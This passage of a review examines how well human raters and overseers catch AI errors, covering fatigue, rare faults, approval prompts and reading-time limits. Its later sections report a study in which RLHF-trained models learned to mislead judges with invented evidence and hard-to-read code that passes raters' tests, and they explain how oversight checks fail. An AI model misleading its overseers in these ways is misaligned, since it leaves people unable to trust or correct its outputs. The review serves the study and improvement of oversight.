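| Kompatscher and colleagues | 10 | Groups instead of pairs | 46% less per preference | Higher, by users' accounts | Errors fell 2 points |
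| Merker and colleagues | 12 | Explanation before the comparisons | | Lower | Software learned the goals better |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | 18 | Changed words in black | Shorter per batch | No significant difference | |
| *AIANO* | 15 | New tool with AI assistance | 40% shorter | Lower | Recall rose from 78% to 88% |

Screen layout and instructions change effort and error in such varied combinations that measuring one cannot replace measuring the other. Workload scores are also hard to compare unless it is clear whether people worked for a fixed time or completed a fixed amount of work.

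### Sliders, labelled points and blank lines

In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative 100 product reviews were, with ten ratings per review on each of six scales. Workers chose one of seven labelled points, dragged a slider, or clicked anywhere on a blank line. Each of these three formats also had a version with separate questions for positive and negative feelings.

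The figures below show the reliability of one person's score. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reviews.

| Scale | One question | Separate positive and negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven labelled points | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The single slider was also the quickest, and each version with separate questions took longer than its single counterpart. A slider's starting position can influence the answer. The blank line avoids this but was less reliable.

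These differences affect how many raters a project needs. If one score has reliability r, the average of k scores has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A single slider score has a reliability of 0.74. Matching that requires averaging 1.6 scores on the blank line, where a single score has a reliability of 0.64, or 1.9 on the seven-point scale with separate questions, where it is 0.60. A poor choice of scale could therefore nearly double the rater-hours, even before counting the slower responses. The choice matters much less when many people rate each item. With ten raters, reliability was between 0.92 and 0.96 for every scale.

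Han and colleagues also tested best-worst sets of four items, the format used in the study of Swedish expressions. They cite an earlier finding that this format takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning items to categories. Their own method repeats this over several rounds, which multiplies the time again. They recommend the slider for large datasets because its scores produced a similar ranking of the reviews.

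The layout can also affect which answers people give. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a screen on which crowdworkers labelled tweets as hate speech or offensive language. The version changed the share of tweets they flagged and the performance of models trained on their labels. The study didn't establish why. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove such an effect if they all used the same screen.

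### Changing only the guidelines

The Duolingo English Test is an online language exam that universities use in admissions. AI detectors flag possible signs of cheating, and human proctors review the alerts alongside a recording of the exam. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by a Duolingo engineer, describes an experiment on whether proctors notice when an alert is wrong. The team published the experiment in October 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*.

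The researchers took old sessions without cheating, added fabricated alerts for copy-typing (typing out a text instead of composing one), and mixed the sessions into the proctors' ordinary work. Proctors accepted half of these seeded errors. The same proctors scored above 90% on the company's regular accuracy checks.

The team then rewrote the guidelines to tell proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that the final decision was theirs. Proctors now had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. The team did not change the detector or the screen.

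| Measure | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The fault to catch here is a false alert, so the first row is the catch rate and the second is the false alarm rate. By the earlier formula, d′ is 0 + 1.34 = 1.34 under the old guidelines and 0.55 + 1.13 = 1.68 under the new ones. The proctors became better at telling false alerts from genuine ones, and the fall in c means they also became more willing to reject alerts in general.

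Under the same model, if the proctors had only grown more sceptical, with d′ still at 1.34, they would have rejected 58% of fabricated alerts while rejecting 13% of genuine ones. Scepticism therefore accounts for about 8 of the 21 percentage points, and better discrimination for the other 13.

Whether the new guidelines lead to more correct decisions depends on how many alerts are false. If 100 of 1,000 alerts were false, the new guidelines would clear 21 more honest test takers but let off 36 more cheats. If 300 were false, they would clear 63 more honest test takers and let off 28 more cheats. The two increases are equal when 16% of alerts are false. An exam provider might accept letting off more than one extra cheat for each extra honest test taker cleared, since someone falsely accused can lose a university place.

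The researchers ran one study after the other instead of randomly assigning proctors to the old or new guidelines, which is an important weakness in the comparison. The proctors may have gained experience in between, or the second set of sessions may have been easier to judge. The guidelines are still a plausible cause of the improvement, because people who have to find evidence can't simply agree with the alert. The crowdworkers who had to paste in an excerpt to support their judgment also became more accurate, though they took two seconds longer. Lee gives no review times, so we don't know how much time the new guidelines added for the proctors.

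Lee also describes how a badly worded question can turn a correct judgment into a wrong label. Suppose a detector mistakes a hearing aid for headphones, and the question on the screen is whether to flag the session. The proctor answers "no" because hearing aids are allowed. If the developers treat that answer as feedback on the detector, they train it to ignore objects that look like headphones. Asking separately what the object is and whether it breaks the rules would take one more click and avoid the mistake.

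### Three months of overseeing a chatbot

Most of these experiments lasted less than a few hours. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on the chatbot's behaviour.

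The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors also didn't know whether their feedback had any effect.

In week 9, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with other tutors, message students, and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the chatbot's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less.

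The filter helped most with the monotony, because tutors could choose the conversations that interested them. They also liked sharing conversations, which some had already been doing privately. But their ratings didn't always match what they said. After the changes, seven of the eight rated their connection to other people through the work the same as before or lower. Ratings of how tolerable the workload was also fell slightly, perhaps because the end of term was busier.

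Eight people are too few for statistical tests, and the researchers introduced all six changes together. They also didn't measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study can't show whether more interesting work made oversight more accurate.

The tutors' main complaint was still that they couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered. A better screen could do little about that, because the researchers had used their feedback to change the chatbot only once.

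## Do people judge worse the longer they go on?

People often judge worse as they go on, but tiredness is only one possible reason. In the vigilance decrement, attention fades during a long watch. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if they have only just started. In habituation, people respond less to something that keeps repeating, such as a prompt they have already approved fifty times. Someone whose AI agent asks permission before every email could experience all three in one afternoon, and a break would not fix them all.

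### Long watches

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its rare double jumps. Detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and that half of it comes in the first 15.

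Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that such monitoring is demanding, whereas researchers used to think of it as easy work during which people simply became drowsy. They cite questionnaires, physiological measurements and brain imaging as evidence that watching takes effort and that people become more distressed as the task gets harder. Counting clicks would therefore miss most of the effort of an overseer who only has to watch.

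A falling catch rate could mean that people have become worse at telling signals from noise (a lower d′) or more reluctant to report a signal (a higher c). Hemmerich and colleagues describe a continuing disagreement over which explanation is right. Some researchers attribute much of the decline to reluctance, which they link to motivation. One analysis found that reluctance, lower sensitivity and lapses of attention all contributed, but later studies using the same method confirmed only reluctance and lapses. The answer matters for oversight because a reminder or a reward might correct reluctance, while a loss of sensitivity would probably require a rest.

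It is also unclear how well these results apply to raters. In the clock test, anyone who looks away when the signal appears misses it for good, whereas a chatbot's answer stays on the screen until the rater moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far the findings extend to places such as offices, because many laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding. The clock test most resembles the job of someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past and has to stop a bad one in time.

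### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment on this effect in visual search, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, where half showed cancer. The last two rows below apply the earlier formulas to the published rates.

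| Measure | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The test session lasted about three hours, yet the radiologists missed fewer cancers than in the clinic. The rarity of cancer in the clinic seems to have mattered more than the length of the session. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably cared more about real patients than about a test, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic. The differences in false alarms and d′ could both be due to chance in a set of 100 cases.

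*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smallest studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

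The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A user who approves an agent's commands may get similar feedback each time a command runs without trouble.

Rarity also affects how people search. When threats are rare in baggage screening, people look at fewer objects in each image and are quicker to answer that there is no threat, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A rater who expects sound answers might likewise stop reading before the paragraph with the wrong deadline.

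Having several people judge each item doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate further, because adding people makes the majority worse when each person misses more than half of the cases they are looking for. Pooling helped the lawyers in JudgmentBench because each of them was right more often than not.

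Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment on a website where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the real work but varied it among test images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancers when half the test images were cancerous than when 20% were. Seeding errors to measure raters can therefore also change how they judge. But the extra test items take time, and raters who expect more faults are likely to raise more false alarms.

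### The fiftieth approval prompt

Repeating the same answer can also make it a habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people searching for rare targets sometimes develop a motor bias, a habit of movement that makes them give the usual answer too quickly. Approval prompts seem likely to encourage this, because they look alike and people can dismiss nearly all of them with the same button.

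The largest test of such prompts comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026) calls them developers. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was about.

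Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published the study to justify this change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly.

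The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people stop reading prompts, but doesn't prove it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Session length also explains only a small part of the failure. Even early on, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If the catch rate had stayed at 17%, testers would have stopped about 36 more commands out of 1,053. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, and others may have taken less care because nothing of their own was at risk. Shorter sessions would do little about either problem.

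Any of the three effects could have contributed to the decline. Further experiments could separate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Effect | What it depends on | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | Spread the same number of prompts over a longer or shorter session |
| Low-prevalence effect | How rarely a prompt is dangerous | Change the share of dangerous prompts in sessions of the same length |
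| Habituation | How often the same prompt has appeared | Change the look of the prompt or the required response, and keep the rest the same |

Anthropic also reports that users of the real product approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

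The gap between 97% and 39% shows that users don't approve everything they are shown. But it doesn't cleanly measure habituation, because users have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They may reject a safe plan because they want a different feature or have thought of a better approach. A command that carries out a small part of an agreed plan gives them much less to object to.

### Could 97% be the right approval rate?

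A high approval rate alone can't show that many users are clicking by reflex, because an attentive user should also approve nearly every command if nearly every command is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are doing this.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. With invented numbers, an attentive user and an inattentive one could both approve exactly 97%:

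| User | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | Total refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90 of 100 | 210 of 9,900 | 300 | 3.3 |
| Inattentive | 14 of 100 | 286 of 9,900 | 300 | 0.8 |

The attentive user lets 10 dangerous commands through and the inattentive one lets 86 through. A company would need both the catch rate and the false alarm rate to tell the two users apart.

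In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts who checked the system's output caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

Anthropic reports how often the testers in its experiment refused dangerous commands, but not how often they refused safe ones. If they refused 3% of safe commands, as users of the real product do, their d′ would be about 0.8 overall and 0.2 after 50 prompts. At 0.2, they would have been only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

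The time between a prompt and the user's click would also help. At the mouse-tracking study's pace of a third of a second per word, a 20-word command takes almost seven seconds to read. A user who approves it in half a second can't have read it at that pace, although an experienced developer may recognise a familiar command at a glance.

Even if users do click without reading, that could be a sensible use of their time. Evans and colleagues point out that caution is usually wise when reporting very rare events. Suppose careful reading takes ten seconds longer per prompt and turns the inattentive user in the table into the attentive one. Over 10,000 prompts, that is about 28 extra hours of reading to stop 76 more dangerous commands, or 22 minutes for each. This is clearly worthwhile if a dangerous command can delete a company's database. But if only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, each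 additional catch takes about 37 hours, and careful reading is worthwhile only if the damage would be worse than losing about a week's work.

So the case against the prompts depends on how often real commands are dangerous and how much damage they do. Anthropic has some data on this from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the sessions where users approved the actions themselves, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. These approvals were probably mistakes. But flagged sessions are more likely than others to contain harm, so the figure doesn't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use.

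The objection is much weaker against the experiment. The researchers chose a clearly dangerous command, so approving it was wrong however safe the other commands were. That makes the 13.6% better evidence of poor checking than the 97%, although the experiment's participants had no project of their own to protect.

### Drift over weeks of labelling

Raters can change over weeks of labeling in ways that a single session wouldn't reveal. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language they spoke natively. The students mostly chose between positive, negative and neutral. Over seven batches and about ten weeks, their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

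The students also gave longer runs of the same label as they went on. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the three students. The researchers interpret this as a sign of "autopilot", where someone repeats a label without thinking.

Longer runs can also have an innocent cause. If tweets arrive in random order and a share p of them gets each label, the average run length is about

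1 / (1 − sum of p² over the labels)

If three equally common labels come in random order, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 tweets long. The final dataset was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which raises the average to 1.6. If one student started labeling 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, it would be 1.85 even if they read every tweet carefully. The runs may therefore reflect a change in the tweets or in a student's idea of "neutral". Comparing each student's runs with the length expected from their own mix of labels would better test whether they were labeling on autopilot.

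Working faster doesn't seem to explain the falling agreement either. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. Longer tweets didn't produce noticeably more disagreement.

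Agreement depended most on how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret unclear cases similarly. They also note that the later batches overlapped with university tests and deadlines, which may have led the students to spread out their work.

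Another possibility is that the students sometimes worked side by side. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but 901 tweets received all three labels within a minute, which would be surprising if the students had worked separate schedules. If they discussed some of these tweets, that would have inflated the early agreement, and part of the later fall would be due to those discussions ending rather than to worse judgment.

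A direct test would be to give raters some of the same items again weeks later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions to find out whether raters have stable preferences, and the same repeats would show whether a rater's standards had changed. Unlike agreement between raters, a rater's consistency on repeated items can't fall just because the new items are harder. Researchers would still need items with known answers to tell whether the later judgments were worse or merely different.

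### Auditing the rater's state

Drift would be especially harmful in RLHF if many raters drifted in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, proposed an audit for one version of this problem. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. A reward model trained on these raters' choices would favour such answers too.

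So far, they have shown only that the mathematics would allow this. Suppose strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of picking the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, the comforting answer now wins 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 53% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but wouldn't bring it back to 50%. In a reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula, the comforting answer's score rises relative to the other by

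ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

Training can amplify this small advantage. Developers often add a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the AI close to its original behaviour. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of the AI giving the comforting answer rather than the other by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, those odds more than triple.

The 20% and the 15 points are illustrative, and nobody has measured either figure in RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and that there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen, but only the companies that hold the raters' records can test this.

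The planned pilot study wouldn't test it either. It would measure how comforting the answers from three versions of one open model are, and check whether the software can do this reliably. GPT-4o, an AI, supplied preference ratings used to train that model, so a more comforting style couldn't be traced to tired or distressed people. A better experiment would have the same raters compare similar pairs before and after a demanding shift, and would randomly assign some of them to easier material.

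### Fatigue from overseeing AI

There is some evidence that overseeing AI tires people at work, but it is self-reported. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group and University of California, Riverside survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity.

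That question combines oversight with ordinary use, and it asks people to identify the cause of their own tiredness. In a separate, more direct comparison, workers whose AI tasks required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). However, people with a lot of AI output to check may also have harder jobs. The survey didn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes they caught, so it can't show that tired overseers are less accurate.

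In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes this exhaustion from the inattention of people who have too little to do. People who check a constant flow of doubtful text may need fewer AI systems to supervise, while those who approve work that is nearly always right may need regular practice at doing the task themselves. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. If software removes most of the faulty outputs before a person sees them, that person has less to read, but the remaining faults are rarer and so easier to miss.

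## What happens to time and error as the outputs become longer and harder?

Even a rested, attentive rater can miss faults if an output is too long to read in the time available or too hard to check. Reported times per comparison range from a few seconds for short clips to over an hour for professional work, and experts who spend that long still often disagree. When raters have a fixed amount of time, their errors can rise sharply if training has made the outputs more persuasive.

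### The reading-time floor

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most read between 175 and 300. People reading in a second language are slower. Textbooks often give 300 as the average, partly because early researchers used easy texts and tests that lasted only a minute or two.

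People can read a text faster if they give up some understanding. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students averaged 202 words a minute when they read short patient cases to understand them, and 471 when they skimmed for the gist.

These rates set a minimum time for any judgment that depends on reading the whole output. An average reader needs 2,000 / 238 = 8.4 minutes to read two 1,000-word answers, before any checking. The table gives the minimum in minutes for texts of different lengths, assuming three words for every four tokens, the pieces of text that language models process.

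| Text | Words | Slow (175) | Average (238) | Fast (300) | Skimming (471) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pair of answers in the mouse-tracking study | 272 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Pair of AI-written stories | 900 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Two 1,000-word answers | 2,000 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Passage of 5,000 tokens | 3,750 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| AI reasoning of 8,000 tokens | 6,000 | 34.3 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 12.7 |

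A rater whose logged time is well below the "fast" column almost certainly didn't read the full text. Brysbaert found that people either read or scan, and found no evidence that they can choose among several reading speeds. So a rater who takes four minutes over two new 1,000-word answers has probably skimmed both or skipped about half the text. The fastest of the students who compared AI-written stories got through about 500 words a minute, which is a skimming pace.

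A long logged time doesn't show that the rater read everything, because part of it may have been a break. The minimum time needed to read the outputs is shorter if the rater has already read one of them, or if the screen marks the few places where they differ.

Looking for faults slows people down further. Some old reading tests resembled a search for seeded errors, with students ticking a word that spoiled the sense of each short paragraph. Brysbaert reports that students typically read 309 words a minute on a test with easy texts. They averaged 212 on one test with college-level texts and between 130 and 154 on another. At 130 words a minute, the two 1,000-word answers would take over 15 minutes. The tests also differed in length and in how noticeable the odd word was, so harder texts may explain only part of the gap.

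Eye-tracking results in *One page of text* are consistent with this, as people took much longer to look for spelling mistakes than to read normally. Spelling mistakes are visible on the page, but a rater has to look up whether a landlord has 30 days or 60. The fact-checkers in the Japanese study needed about 35 minutes for a single answer.

### From seconds to an hour

The longest comparison times come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and would take an experienced professional seven hours on average. The finished work might be a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. Experts in each task's occupation received the request and up to 17 reference files, ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had made them, and justified their rankings in writing. Each comparison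 took over an hour on average.

Checking was still much quicker than doing the task, but the hours add up. The researchers collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each, that is about a year's work for one person.

Even so, the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would mean each expert was right about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). But the experts also considered style, structure and appearance, and competent people can differ on those. The 29% disagreement therefore includes both mistakes and differences in taste, and a second hour of checking would probably reduce only the mistakes.

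Judgments about very long videos took less time, but raters had a lot of help. In *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026), an AI model wrote questions about collections of about 100 hours of video. Each question required evidence from two half-hour segments. The model also wrote a correct answer and four worse ones with false visual details, such as the wrong colour for an object. Crowdworkers then chose the better of two answers.

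The workers' median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes per judgment. Watching both segments at normal speed would take an hour, so these times are too short for a full viewing. The workers could be this quick because the screen showed key moments that another AI model had found for each part of the question and each sentence of the answers. It also underlined the differences between the two answers. Of 456 ratings, 93.0% favoured the intended answer.

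Nobody did the task without these aids, so the study didn't measure how much time they saved. The study also removed most of the search, because the researchers already knew which two segments contained the evidence. When AI judges had to search a whole collection, the best retrieval method found the right segments only 37.9% of the time. The 93.0% may also be too high because the model that picked out the key moments had earlier screened the wrong answers, and the researchers kept only sets that it could rank correctly from the video. The workers therefore never saw the kinds of errors this model couldn't detect.

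The times below are for comparisons only.

| Study | What raters compared | Time per comparison | Agreement or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Two short robot clips | 6.9 s | |
| Minni and colleagues | Two captioned pictures | 9.45 s | 95% agreement |
| Yang and colleagues | Two pieces of legal work | 1.92 min | 67% matched the intended order |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long chatbot answers | 7 min | Kappa of 0.47 |
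| Islam and Song | Two answers about long videos | 7 to 11 min | 93% matched the intended answer |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Two pieces of professional work | Over 1 hour | 71% agreement |

The times suggest a trend, but they don't show how quickly time grows with length or difficulty, because the studies used different raters and methods. Some raters had to write a justification while others only clicked, and some of the times are medians while others are averages. The last column doesn't follow the times because it depends more on whether one option is clearly better. For example, an answer that gives an object the wrong colour is clearly wrong, but raters may disagree about which of two competent slide decks is better.

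To measure how time and error change as outputs get longer, researchers would need the same raters to look for the same kind of fault at several lengths. For example, they could put a wrong rental deadline in answers of 200, 1,000 and 5,000 words, then record how long each judgment takes and how often raters catch the error at each length.

### A fixed time limit and more persuasive answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models of about seven billion parameters with RLHF. They had people judge the models' outputs from before and after this training, under the same time limit.

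In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced each output.

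The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from comparisons of chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot, people wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

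None of the training made the models noticeably more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for reading and 14.3 for programming.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted: before | After | All verdicts that were wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
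| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The catch rate is 100% minus what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. The catch rate fell 24.1 points in the first row, from 59.0% to 34.9%, and 18.3 points for programming. The researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the change.

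If people had simply become more willing to approve outputs, they would have accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer correct ones. The total share of wrong verdicts also rose, so people seem to have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. With the specific reward model, they did worse than random guessing.

The raters tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the original model's, and writing slightly more tests. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes allowed with both models, so the logged times can't show whether one model's outputs needed more time than the other's.

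An average reader gets through about 714 words within the three-minute limit, less than a fifth of the passage, and someone skimming gets through less than two fifths. So the raters had to rely largely on the model's argument and whichever parts of the passage they looked up.

After training, the arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Some quoted real fragments of the passage selectively. The wrong programs became harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, but they passed the tests that raters wrote. One program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

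### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may have caused much of this effect. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It's not surprising that this model learned to be persuasive, since it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

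Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. But the other changes were enough to stop accuracy from falling as the reward rose.

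The replication did not include human raters and retrained only one of the three models. In the programming task, the researchers found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and that programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but they haven't tested whether it did. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but question how strongly ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour.

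Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes either. That describes a hurried rater reasonably well, but the original paper didn't mention it and presented the training as standard practice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

The objection is much weaker against the findings about the raters. However the persuasive outputs came about, people judged them under the same time limit as the earlier outputs and caught 35% of the errors, down from 59%. A developer who knows only that raters spent three minutes per item therefore can't infer the catch rate.

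### Reading a model's reasoning

Some AI models write out long reasoning before they answer, and people could in principle read it for warning signs. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this with seven graduate students in computer science. The students saw a harmful request, such as how to smuggle drugs, and the model's reasoning about it, then predicted whether the model would refuse or give a harmful answer.

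About half the students first received 100 labelled examples to learn from. This group was right on 76% of the 60 test items, and the others on 78%. Up to 75% of the answers in the source data were harmful, so someone who predicted "harmful" every time might have done almost as well. The examples didn't help much, though with three or four people in each group, the two-point difference means little.

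The students described the work as cognitively taxing and time-consuming. In interviews, one estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours, and another estimated 20, or between 7 and 12 minutes per example. These figures are not logged times or workload scores, but they are plausible because the models in the wider study produced up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes about 25 minutes to read.

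Besides being long, the reasoning often didn't reveal what the model would do next, even though it was in clear English. A model might write that a request was illegal and then carry it out anyway. Some students resorted to unreliable cues, such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal". A simple statistical classifier trained on the same 100 examples made better predictions using the model's internal activity instead of its text. More time with the text might therefore not have helped the students much.

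### What an interface can and can't relieve

A rater may miss a fault because they have too little time to find it, because they don't know enough to recognise it, or because training has shaped the output to look right. The error rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes, which call for different remedies.

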